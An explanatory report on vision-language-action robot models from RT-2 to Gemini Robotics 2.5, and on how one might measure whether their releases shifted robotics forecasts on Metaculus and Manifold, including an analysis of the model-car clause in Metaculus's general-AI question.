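# Robotics forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold before and after vision-language-action model releases

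## Vision-language-action models and the platforms that forecast robotics

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one on a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it starts out able to recognize some objects, such as a strawberry or a dishwasher. Google DeepMind introduced the name in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. Developers have since used other VLAs to fold laundry, clear tables and control humanoid robots.

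Metaculus and Manifold are forecasting platforms where people make numerical predictions about future events. They carry questions about robots, such as when one will assemble a model car, whether one will do household chores by a certain year, and how many humanoids companies will sell. These forecasts seem likely to change when a laboratory shows a better robot. Checking whether they did requires dates for both the releases and the forecasts, and some understanding of what each consists of.

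### How a VLA turns pictures and words into movement

Before 2023, researchers mostly used language models in robotics as planners. The model broke an instruction into standard steps such as picking and placing, and a separate controller carried these out without the model's general knowledge. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) asked whether the large pretrained network could control the robot's arm directly.

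They started with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word fragment or a number. To make the model output movements, they wrote the movements as text. The model receives the camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and it answers with eight whole numbers. The first is a signal for ending the task, the next three give the displacement of the robot's hand, three more give its rotation, and the last sets the gripper.

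Each number except the stop signal stands for a continuous quantity that the researchers divided into 256 equal bins. If the hand could move between −10 and +10 centimetres along one axis in a single step (an invented range), each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide, and bin 128, in the middle, would mean almost no movement. One training example pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by the numbers "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". Software turns the numbers back into a command, the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

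RT-2 came in versions built on two existing networks, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1000, so the action bins could use those. PaLM-E lacked these, so the researchers overwrote its 256 least used tokens. During robot tasks, they restricted the output to valid action tokens because the robot can't execute ordinary text.

The training data mixed web material, such as captions and questions about pictures, with demonstrations collected on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues found that this mixture produced better generalisation than robot data alone, and they think this is because the network kept more of what it had learned from the web. RT-2 could use its web knowledge of things to put an object on a named number or choose a rock as an improvised hammer, neither of which appeared in the robot data, but they state explicitly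 that web training gave the robot no new motions. Assembling a model car depends on fine movements, so RT-2 is seriously limited as evidence for forecasting when a robot will do it.

It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran on remote machines and issued one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters issued about five.

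Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), at the American start-up Physical Intelligence, changed the form of the output in *π0*. Their model, π0 (also written pi0), joins PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to a smaller network of 300 million parameters called the action expert. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints, and outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions as continuous values rather than bins.

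The method that produces the chunk is flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible set of actions. In training, the researchers take a real chunk of actions A from a demonstration, draw random noise ε, and blend the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real actions). The network receives the blend x together with the images, instruction and joint angles, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the actions, A − ε. (The paper prints ε − A, which is inconsistent with its own rule for generating actions.) When the robot is running, A is unknown, so the network starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time predicting a direction and moving a tenth of the way along it.

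For example, suppose the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. The direction is the difference between them, 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 lead from −0.4 to 0.8. A real network predicts the direction imperfectly and corrects it at each step, and does this for every joint and all 50 moments at once.

Generating actions π0's way is faster in practice than writing them as tokens. In RT-2's format, 50 actions would take 400 tokens, generated one at a time. π0 refines all 50 actions together in ten passes, and it can reuse its processing of the images and the instruction across all ten. Black and colleagues report control at up to 50 actions a second, which they needed for tasks such as folding laundry. In January 2025, however, Physical Intelligence published a more compact way of writing actions as tokens, and it later released both π0 and a token-based version of it for free.

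π0's training matters as much as its output method. Black and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, covering 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus a public dataset from 22 robots. The base model could follow instructions but performed many tasks only with what they call "rudimentary proficiency". For the hard tasks, they trained it further on selected, high-quality demonstrations. They reason that good demonstrations contain few mistakes and so teach little about recovering from them, while the messier data teaches recovery but not efficiency. A video of π0 folding laundry therefore shows a model with extra training for laundry, and a forecaster who mistakes it for the base model will overestimate how general the robot is.

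Since 2025, Google DeepMind has directed the VLA with a second model, called an embodied reasoning (ER) model, which is a stronger version of the older planner. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the ER model processes live video, plans the steps of a task, uses a VLA or another control program to carry out each movement, and checks whether each step has succeeded before starting the next. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) gives an example of a VLA controlling Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and places it in the bin. Parada concedes that the robots still move slowly.

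### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The word "release" covers several kinds of event. Google DeepMind published a paper about RT-2 but did not share the model. Physical Intelligence announced π0 on 31 October 2024 but did not make it available for download until 4 February 2025, according to the dated list on the company's home page as of 28 October 2026. A forecaster who relies on demonstration videos would have reacted to π0 in autumn 2024, while one who waits for other laboratories to try a model could not have reacted until around spring 2025.

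The same list supplies the dates for Physical Intelligence's later models. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) and the company's announcement of the same name (Physical Intelligence, 2026) are both dated 16 April 2026. In the announcement, the company reports the "first signs" of a model recombining skills from different tasks to solve new ones. Its example is a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no laundry folding by that robot.

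Google DeepMind's releases began in March 2025 with the technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025). A copy of Wikipedia's article *Gemini Robotics* gives the launch date as 12 March and lists Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the companies with access. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 1.5 that September. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is a reasoning model, not a VLA, and is in the table only because forecasters may have read it as robotics news. The news site TestingCatalog covered it in *Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. The most recent entry is the VLA that Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026.

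| Date | Model | What was new | Could outsiders use it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | RT-2 | It wrote robot actions as text tokens, and its authors coined the term VLA for this kind of model. | No. | Brohan and colleagues |
| 31 October 2024 | π0 | It generated continuous chunks of actions by flow matching. | Not at first; weights and code became public on 4 February 2025. | Black and colleagues; Physical Intelligence |
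| 12 March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | It brought Google's Gemini 2.0 model to robot control, with a separate ER version. | Trusted testers only. | *Gemini Robotics* |
| 22 April 2025 | π0.5 | It could clean up a kitchen or bedroom that was entirely new to it. | Not at first; the company published the weights in September 2025. | Physical Intelligence |
| 24 June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | It ran on the robot's own hardware. | Trusted testers only. | *Gemini Robotics* |
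| 25 September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | It learned across different robot bodies, which sped up the learning of skills. | Select partners for the VLA; any developer for ER 1.5. | Google DeepMind |
| 17 November 2025 | π\*0.6 | It improved through reinforcement learning, that is, from the results of its own attempts. | Through partnerships with the company. | Physical Intelligence; Physical Intelligence's post of February 2026 |
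| 16 April 2026 | π0.7, "a Steerable Model with Emergent Capabilities" | It followed new instructions and did some tasks absent from its training data. | No open release at launch; a beta service for the company's "latest robotics models" began on 13 October 2026. | Physical Intelligence; Physical Intelligence |
| April 2026 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (reasoning model) | It could read instruments such as pressure gauges. | Yes, through Google's developer services. | TestingCatalog |
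| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | It controlled a whole humanoid, where earlier versions controlled the upper body. | Early-access partners for the VLA; any developer for ER 2. | Parada |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Google presents it as its most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. | The announcement's summary gives no terms of access. | Parada |

Nearly everything in the novelty column comes from the models' own developers, and none of it is a success rate. The access column shows that Google lets any developer use its planners but has kept its VLAs for partners. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* mentions a waitlist for the latest generation. Physical Intelligence gave away its early VLAs but moved to a hosted service for the later ones. Independent tests could therefore follow quickly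 for some releases, while for others forecasters had little evidence beyond the company's own videos.

The table also omits many VLAs. An academic group released OpenVLA in June 2024, the humanoid maker Figure showed its Helix model in February 2025, and the chip company NVIDIA released GR00T N1 on 18 March 2025, six days after Gemini Robotics. Either of those March releases could have moved a forecast in the second half of the month.

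### How Metaculus and Manifold produce a number

Metaculus collects forecasts from its members and pays for them only in occasional prize tournaments. A member enters a probability or, for some questions, a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus resolves each question according to its written criteria and scores the forecasts.

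One Metaculus score for yes-or-no questions gives a forecast 100 × (log₂ p + 1) points, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns nothing either way. A forecast of 80% earns about 68 points if the event happens and loses about 132 if it does not. Under this rule, members do best on average by entering the probability they believe. The incentive is weaker for long-range robotics questions, because someone who forecasts a robot for the 2030s may get no score for a decade and loses little by leaving an old forecast in place after a new model comes out.

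Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Users buy YES or NO shares in an outcome, and each share pays one mana if its side wins. The price of a YES share serves as the probability. Users usually trade with an automated pool rather than another person. The pool holds both kinds of share and updates the price after every purchase, in the simplest case by keeping the product of the two holdings constant.

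A Manifold pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares gives a probability of 50%. If a user spends 50 mana on YES, the pool converts the money into 50 shares of each kind, making 150 and 150, then gives the user YES shares until the product of the two holdings is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 NO and about 67 YES shares, so the probability, which is the NO holding divided by the total, rises to 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise it to only 52%. A sudden jump on a small Manifold market may therefore come from one person's trade, so the market's size should be reported with any figure from it.

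Manifold also differs in that any user can create a question, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. Two markets about "household robots" can therefore cover quite different machines.

Prices on real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket can also be read as probabilities. A contract typically pays one dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. These contracts suit events that have a near deadline and can be settled by public information, such as whether a company starts selling a named robot before the end of a year. They are less suitable for distant milestones because a trader's money is tied up until the contract pays.

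### Date questions and deadline questions

Robotics forecasts come in two forms. The answer to a date question is a probability distribution over when something will happen, which the platform summarises by its median and two quartiles. The answer to a deadline question is a single probability that something will happen before a fixed date.

Suppose a question about when a robot will do some household task has a lower quartile of 2029, a median of 2033 and an upper quartile of 2045, each meaning the start of that year. The forecast gives a 25% chance that a robot does the task before 2029, a 50% chance that one does it before 2033, and a 25% chance that it happens in 2045 or later, or never. The median is the halfway point in probability, not the most likely year. It is much closer to the lower quartile than to the upper one, as is often the case in technology forecasts, because there is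 a limit to how early an event can happen but not to how late. A wide range can come from members who hold firm, conflicting views or from members who are all unsure, so the quartiles don't measure disagreement.

A forecast on a date question implies answers to many deadline questions. With the figures above, the probability should be 50% for "before 2033?" and 25% for "before 2029?". A single deadline forecast does not determine the median date, because 25% by 2029 is consistent with a median of either 2033 or 2060.

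The two forms also respond differently to the same news. The invented forecast gains 25 percentage points between 2029 and 2033, or about 6 a year, and another 25 between 2033 and 2045, or about 2 a year. If a robot release persuaded everyone that the task would come one year sooner, the median would move twelve months earlier. A question with a 2031 deadline would rise by about 6 points, and one with a 2040 deadline by about 2, which a few careless trades could hide. Even without news, if a year passes and no robot has done the task, the chance of meeting a fixed deadline tends to shrink and the median date tends to slip later, so a forecast that held still over that year may already reflect some good news about robots.

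## How to measure whether a release moved a forecast

The simplest test is to take a reading of a robotics question shortly before a release and another some weeks later, then calculate the difference. Each reading is one forecast value from a page captured on a known date, and the time between the two is the event window. The difference alone can't isolate the effect of the release, because robotics forecasts also respond to AI news unrelated to robots. If an impressive chatbot came out in the same weeks, for example, members might bring forward every AI date on the site. The test therefore also needs readings from the same two days for a comparison question, which should be exposed to the same general AI news but not to the robotics news.

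Take an invented case. Over six weeks in early 2025, the median of a robotics question moves from January 2035 to January 2034, while the median of the comparison question moves from January 2031 to September 2030. The estimate, in months, is:

effect = (robotics after − robotics before) − (comparison after − comparison before) = −12 − (−4) = −8

General news accounts for four of the twelve months, which leaves eight for the release to explain. Economists call this method difference in differences.

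Metaculus has a fairly suitable pair of questions to compare. Both concern when a form of general AI will first arrive, but the general-AI question (number 5121) includes a robotics test, while the weak general-AI question (number 3479) sets an easier standard without one. Metaculus combines the forecasts on both in the same way.

The subtraction assumes that general news moves both dates by the same number of months, which is doubtful when one event is much further away. In the invented case, the wait on the comparison question shrank by 4 months out of 72, or 5.6%. The same percentage of the robotics question's ten-year wait is nearly 7 months, which leaves only about 5 months for the release. A release can also affect the comparison question. Gemini Robotics was built on Google's Gemini 2.0, so a forecaster impressed by the robot might become more optimistic about AI in general and move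 both dates. The subtraction would then remove part of the release's real effect.

### How quickly the community prediction can react

A Metaculus reading also depends on how the site combines forecasts. Recent forecasts count for more in the community prediction, which Metaculus designed to respond to big changes of opinion without following outliers. The calculation puts the members' current forecasts in order from 1, the oldest, to n, the newest, and gives forecast number k a weight proportional to

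e^√k

A forecast that is m places behind the newest one therefore has e^(√(n−m) − √n) times the newest one's weight, which is roughly e^(−m/(2√n)) when m is small compared with n. After √n newer forecasts have arrived, an old forecast has about 61% of the newest one's weight. This is why Metaculus users have a rule of thumb that a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts before the community prediction changes substantially.

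For a question with 298 forecasters, √n is about 17. The newest 17 forecasts are 6% of the total but have about 41% of the weight. If all 17 predicted earlier dates than nearly all the older forecasts, the community prediction would fall to around the 15th percentile of those older forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, √n is about 44, and the newest 44 forecasts have about 40% of the weight. The newest 22 or so forecasts make up a majority of the weight in the smaller question, compared with about 59 in the larger one.

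How many weeks this takes depends on how often people forecast on the question. As a Metaculus employee notes in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forecast's weight declines with the number of later forecasts, not with its age. On a question that gets few new forecasts, one from before RT-2 could still carry a lot of weight years afterwards. If a question with 1,900 forecasters received five forecasts a week (again an invented figure), it would need about nine weeks to collect 44. Physical Intelligence announced π0.5 only 41 days after the launch of Gemini Robotics, so the community prediction would still have been adjusting to the first release when the second came out. A community prediction that stays flat after a release is weak evidence that forecasters were unimpressed, unless many of them forecast in that period.

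*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for lag on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If old forecasts were holding the median back, a rise one day should tend to be followed by another the next. On most questions, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall. The paper's explanation is noise, since a stray forecast moves the median on a small question and later forecasts move it back. Only the largest questions had some momentum. Their correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, and the effect was gone by the second day.

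That result is more reassuring for busy questions than for robotics questions. When hardly anyone visits a question, its forecast might take three months to reflect news, and correlations between neighbouring days can't detect such a slow response. The test also excluded date questions. Manifold doesn't have this particular lag because every trade changes the price immediately, although somebody still has to make the trade.

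### How forecasts drift without news

Some forecast movement comes only from the passage of time. A commenter on the same analysis gives the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will land on zero at least once. The probability starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 41% after five days and 10% after nine, although nobody has learned anything new about the die.

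The same reasoning works for robots if λ is the hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Over a short period of Δ years, the chance that it does not happen is 1 − λΔ. There are T/Δ such periods in T years, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λΔ)^(T/Δ), which approaches exp(−λT) as Δ gets smaller. The chance that the event happens within T years is therefore:

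P = 1 − exp(−λT)

On a deadline question, T shrinks every day. Suppose the forecast is 30% with three years left. Solving for λ gives −ln(0.7)/3, or about 0.119 a year. If λ stays the same and no robot succeeds, the forecast should be 21% with two years left and 11% with one. A shortcut avoids λ altogether:

P_new = 1 − (1 − P_old)^(T_new/T_old)

The drop is about 1.3 percentage points over the first eight weeks, which is small compared with ordinary noise. Over a year it is 9 points, so someone who ignored it could mistake a neutral year for a bad one.

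Forecasters who expect this decline shouldn't lower their forecast immediately, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A rational forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later, including the one for the unlikely case in which the event happens. In the example, there is an 11% chance that a robot succeeds in the first year, which would take the forecast to 100%, and an 89% chance that the forecast drops to 21%. The average weighted by these chances is about 30%. Lewis was answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had treated slow, predictable updating as a sign of poor reasoning. Lewis accepts that it sometimes is, but thinks one can tell only from a track record across many questions.

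Date questions drift the other way. The median wait m is the time by which the probability reaches one half, so 1 − exp(−λm) = 1/2, which gives

m = ln 2 / λ

If the hazard rate λ is constant at 0.1 a year, the median wait m is 6.9 years. The wait doesn't depend on today's date, so each month that passes without the event moves the median date a month later.

For a difficult robot task, this probably overstates the drift. Few people think a robot will do next month what no robot has come close to doing, so the hazard starts near zero and rises as robots improve. When a year passes without the event, a forecaster removes the probability assigned to that year and scales up the rest. If that year had a q% probability, the new median is the date at percentile 50 + q/2 of the old forecast. The earlier forecast, with a median of 2033 and an upper quartile of 2045, gains about 2 percentage points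 a year after 2033. If it gave the coming year 1%, the new median would be at the old 50.5th percentile, about three months later. If it gave the year 4%, the new median would be nearly a year later.

Much of the drift cancels when the robotics question and the comparison question both ask for a date, but not when one asks for a date and the other asks whether something will happen by a deadline. Drift in the first is measured in months and drift in the second in percentage points, so each forecast needs its own correction before the two are compared.

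Forecasts can also have a predictable trend when no deadline is involved. Lewis's example is the 2022 French presidential election, with Emmanuel Macron as a 60% favourite several months before the vote. The next piece of evidence will probably favour Macron and might raise the forecast to 63%, while a surprise might lower it to 54%. If good news for Macron is twice as likely as bad, the expected change is zero, but most updates are upward. A robotics market at 85% could likewise rise slowly for months even if no new model affected it. Two readings before the release are much better than one because they show whether the forecast was already moving.

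### Leaks, crowded months and changing crowds

Forecasters often learn about a model before its release. Companies post demonstrations early, journalists report on unreleased models, and a series such as Gemini Robotics leads people to expect the next version. If forecasters were already 80% sure that an improved model was coming, only a fifth of its effect on the forecast would appear when it came out. A small jump on release day can therefore mean that the model was unimportant or that forecasters already expected it. Taking the first reading earlier captures more of the anticipation, but also more of the effect of unrelated news.

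Later releases limit how long after a release a forecast can usefully be read. A reading taken weeks after Gemini Robotics can't separate its effect from that of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which followed within a week. A workable compromise is to take one reading from the four weeks before the release and another from two to eight weeks after it, ending the second period early if another major model arrives. π0 needs two windows, one for its announcement and one for its public release three months later.

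The community prediction can also move when nobody changes their mind. Metaculus illustrates this with three invented forecasters, Alex at 80%, Bailey at 60% and Cedar at 20%. The community prediction is 60%, and it drops to 50% when Bailey withdraws. On 18 June 2025, six days before Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal", its system for automatically withdrawing members' forecasts. If the updates changed which old forecasts still counted, they could have moved the community prediction on many questions at once, and only a comparison question would guard against mistaking that for an effect of the release.

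Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that lets members resubmit an unchanged forecast with the current date, so that it counts as recent. The site presents this as a way to make the community prediction more accurate by separating forecasts that members still believe from ones they have forgotten. After a release, however, a few reaffirmations could pull the median back towards older opinions. Those reaffirmations might come from members who studied the new robot and dismissed it, or from members who never heard of it.

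In small crowds, a single forecaster can have a large effect on the community prediction. Bosse's *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* recalculates that prediction with each forecaster left out in turn and compares the Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In more than 90% of cases, the score changed by no more than 2%, but even on questions with over 100 forecasters, one person could sometimes change it by 5 to 10%. Bosse attributes this partly to the weighted median, which can be "a bit jumpy". If nearly half the weight is at 10% or below and nearly half is at 30% or above, a single forecast can move the median across the gap.

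The community prediction on Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*, which has a deadline at the end of 2027, rose from 10% to 33% between two stored copies of the question's page. The number of forecasters rose from 151 to 162. If the 11 additional forecasters were also the 11 most recent, they held about 38% of the weight in the community prediction and could have produced much of the rise even if none of the other 151 changed their forecasts.

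### Finding the true date of a reading

The order of those two copies is not obvious from their labels. The copy with 151 forecasters is labeled 14 November 2025, and the Metaculus copy with 162 forecasters is labeled 31 October 2025. If those dates were taken literally, the forecast would have fallen from 33% to 10% in two weeks instead of rising.

The copy labelled November is probably older than the one labelled October, because it has 24 comments and the October copy has 29. Members can delete comments, but the total on an open question usually rises. The last date mark on the November copy's chart is 11 June, and the marks are four days apart, so the chart probably ends within a few days of that date.

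The 10% reading dates from June 2025. The axis gives no year, but one comment is dated 21 September 2024 and a later one discusses the effect of the China tariffs on Tesla's production plans, which rules out June 2024. June 2026 is too late, because someone had stored the page by November 2025. The November label may record when a service copied or indexed an old version of the page.

The 33% reading is harder to date because that copy of the page has no chart dates. Based on its 29 comments and its label, the copy dates from after June 2025 and no later than 31 October. The page also prominently shows January 2024, which is the question's opening date but could be mistaken for the date of the reading. A note on the copy reads "15 pp this week", but the arrow showing the direction is missing, so the forecast a week earlier could be either 18% or 48%.

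The most precise of these clues is the end of a chart, which can date a reading to within days. A dated comment gives only the earliest possible date, a storage label gives only the latest, and the counts of comments and forecasters show the order of copies but not their dates. An uncertain date can make a reading useless for testing whether a particular release moved the forecast. For example, the 33% reading could come from any time between mid-June and the end of October 2025, and both Gemini Robotics On-Device and Gemini Robotics 1.5 were released in that period.

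### What complete forecast histories would add

The platforms' own records would solve most of these dating problems. Metaculus's API provides the community prediction, under the name "recency_weighted", along with the number of forecasters and forecasts. According to a third-party guide on skills.sh, logged-in users can also download each question's data as a set of spreadsheet files. Manifold's public API lists individual trades with their times and the probability before and after each one.

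With complete histories, a researcher could read the forecast on the exact days required and count how many forecasts arrived in between. They could also run a placebo test, which measures the change over hundreds of windows of the same length that contain no release. If a fifth of those windows had a change as large as the one after π0, the π0 result would be unremarkable. A researcher can't calculate that baseline from a handful of stored pages. With records of individual forecasts, the researcher could also remove the effect of newcomers by following only the people who forecast both before and after a release.

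No published analysis appears to have measured whether VLA releases moved forecasts. The closest work, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, collected the full histories of 259 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, which suits a study of accuracy but doesn't measure how forecasters responded to a particular robot.

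## What the model-car clause in Metaculus's general-AI question requires

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, opened the general-AI question on Metaculus in August 2020. Members predict when an AI system will first pass four tests, one of which is to assemble a detailed model of a Formula One car. Only that test gives them a direct reason to change their predictions when a better robot appears. How much we can learn about VLAs from the predicted date therefore depends on what the car test requires and how it combines with the other three.

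The tests have changed since the question opened. One of them uses APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers published in May 2021, so the earliest forecasts must have answered a different text. A later version appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question and copies its criteria. Under that version, the system must:

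- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine;
- assemble the model car, or its equivalent, with a robot;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

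The robotic assembly clause requires a system with "general robotic capabilities" that let it "satisfactorily" assemble a circa-2021 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent. The system must work autonomously, but its developers may equip it with "appropriate actuators", meaning arms, grippers or other moving hardware, and give it human-readable instructions. One demonstration of this ability, or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, is enough.

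The question can resolve without a robot building the model car. According to Manifold's copy of the rules, it resolves when the first of three things happens: the developers demonstrate all four abilities, they make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decides by majority vote. A laboratory with a very capable general robot could just announce that the robot could build the Ferrari. Members are therefore also forecasting what developers will be willing to say and what the committee will accept.

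### The Ferrari kit

The clause names no manufacturer, but one kit fits the description. De Agostini released it in 2014 as a partwork, a product sold in instalments, according to *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* in the Scalemates database of scale models. Centauria and Agora Models sold it later. Agora Models' product page, *1979 Ferrari 312 T4*, lists about 450 parts in die-cast metal and plastic. The finished car is 55 centimetres long and weighs 2.65 kilograms.

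The assembly guide, Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari*, has 112 stages in twelve packs. Packs 1, 3, 8 and 12 average about seven numbered steps a stage. At that rate, the whole car would take roughly 800 steps. If a person needed 10 to 20 minutes for each stage (an assumption, not the manufacturer's figure), the build would take between 19 and 37 hours, plus drying time.

Some of those steps should suit a robot. Many parts have pins with a semicircular cross-section that fit only one way round, and many push together without glue. Other steps need much finer work. In the first pack, Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the builder cuts out a decal, soaks it in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides it off its backing with tweezers and positions it with a cotton bud. Plastic glue doesn't stick to chrome, so the builder must also sand the chrome off the joints without touching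 the decals. To fit the first wheel, the builder tightens its screw fully, then loosens it half a turn so the wheel can spin.

The engine may be the hardest part because it has flexible tubes. Agora Models' third pack includes 13 fuel lines between 40 and 100 millimetres long. The builder trims any that are too long, pushes them onto four small connectors, stacks the connectors on the engine and runs 12 of the lines to the injectors along routes shown in a drawing. A soft tube can spring back when a gripper releases it, and the tubes already in place obstruct the next one. If a pipe connector won't go into its hole, the company suggests scraping paint off the pin or enlarging the hole slightly. Before doing either, a robot would need to tell whether the connector was a tight fit or didn't belong in that hole.

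Fitting the rear suspension takes two hands and some patience. In the eighth pack, Agora Models has the builder hold the axle in its seat while lowering a support over it. The builder later starts two screws without tightening them, tightens a third, and then goes back to the first two. The same pack apparently lists the wrong screws for one side. The left suspension attaches with three type G screws, but the step for the right side specifies three type D screws, "like the left". That stage supplies only two type D screws, and the builder has already used one. A person would probably use the spare type G screws from earlier stages, but a robot that followed the text literally could not complete the step.

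The number of parts is a difficulty in its own right. Suppose a robot places each part correctly with probability p and can't undo a mistake. Its chance of finishing a 450-part car is:

P(finished) = p^450

The chance of completing the car is about 1.1% at p = 99% and 64% at p = 99.9%. An even chance requires a p of about 99.85%. A robot that notices and corrects its errors could reach the same odds with a much lower p, although it can't undo a tube cut too short. The developers also need only one success, and with 20 kits, a robot with a 1.1% chance per car would have about a one-in-five chance of completing at least one.

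### Terms that leave room for argument

"Equivalent" could mean another company's kit of similar complexity or any assembly job of similar difficulty. Under the second reading, someone might propose a robot that builds a desktop computer, the subject of Metaculus's question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. A desktop computer has perhaps a dozen main parts, so accepting that task would make the test far easier.

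The word "satisfactorily" sets no tolerances or time limit, so a robot that took a month would qualify. It is also unclear how much of the kit the robot must build. The last ten stages mostly add extras such as a second rear wing, rain tyres and stands for displaying the bodywork, and a committee could reasonably ignore them. Agora Models advertises a working suspension, so a sensible standard might be a car whose wheels turn, whose suspension moves and whose tubes all run to the right places. It is unclear whether a car with crooked decals would fail.

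"Autonomously" rules out a person steering the robot by remote control, but it doesn't settle whether someone may lay out the parts, hand over the tweezers or restart the robot after it stops. "Appropriate actuators" seems to allow a screwdriver in place of a hand, and perhaps clamps made to hold this particular car. With enough special hardware, the test would measure planning more than dexterity, which fits badly with the requirement for general capabilities.

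The most important phrase for VLAs is "single unified system". The system must be integrated enough to, for example, "verbally report its progress and identify objects during model assembly". It must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one kind of task. Matuschak quotes the same definition in notes on AI timelines.

Google's current robots, in which an embodied reasoning model directs a separate VLA, are a difficult case under this definition. The argument that they count as unified looks stronger, because the definition gives examples of what a unified system can do and doesn't specify how its networks connect. On this view, the reasoning model interprets the whole job, can describe it while it happens, and uses the VLA as a tool. The argument against is that the VLA is a sub-system specialised in one of the four tests, which the definition excludes.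 Even if the design qualifies, the same reasoning model, or one integrated with it, would still have to pass the Turing test, the exams and the programming test. RT-2's design would avoid the question of separate sub-systems, since one network both answered questions about pictures and moved the arm.

Forecasters also disagree about whether a narrow system could pass by training for the test. Some think that one system able to do four such different things would have to be broadly capable. Others reply that a laboratory could train a single network on exactly these four tasks, which the wording doesn't forbid. Matuschak made a similar argument about the weak general-AI question, estimating that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass three of its four tests. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system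 a general AI. An undated copy shows 76%, but with only 77 mana traded, the figure reflects only a few people's opinions.

Metaculus does not appear to have publicly ruled on any of these terms, and it has little reason to do so before a developer claims success. Until it rules, two members can watch the same robot video and change their forecasts by very different amounts because one would accept a simple kit and the other would require the Ferrari model.

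### How much robot news reaches the forecast

Even with perfectly clear wording, the question would be a blunt instrument for robotics, because it resolves only when one system has passed all four tests. Suppose that, for some future year, the chances of passing the Turing test, the exams and the programming test are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the chance of passing the robotics test is r. If the four are independent, the chance of passing them all is:

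P = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × r = 0.648r

With r = 0.5, P is about 0.32. If a new VLA leads all forecasters to raise r to 0.6, P rises to about 0.39. A ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of passing the robotics test therefore raises the question's probability by 6.5 points.

The tests are probably not independent, since faster progress in AI would help with all of them. In the extreme case, passing each test depends only on whether overall AI progress has reached a certain level. A system that passes the hardest test then passes all four, so P is the smallest of the four chances. A ten-point rise in the chance of passing the robotics test would raise P by ten points if that test is the hardest, but might not raise it at all if another test is harder.

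| Assumption | P when r = 0.5 | P when r = 0.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 0.32 | 0.39 | 6.5 points |
| Fully dependent, robotics hardest | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 points |
| Fully dependent, Turing test hardest at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |

The effect also changes over time. Suppose that when RT-2 came out in 2023, members gave each of the other three tests an even chance of being passed by the year in question. If the tests were independent, P would have been 0.125r, and the same ten-point gain in robotics would have added only 1.25 points to P. If the other chances later rose to 0.95 each, that gain would add about 8.6 points. Members could therefore respond weakly to RT-2 and strongly to a Gemini Robotics release in 2026 while holding the same opinion of both robots. On a forecast that gains 6 percentage points a year, 1.25 points shifts the date by two and a half months,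 and 8.6 points shifts it by well over a year.

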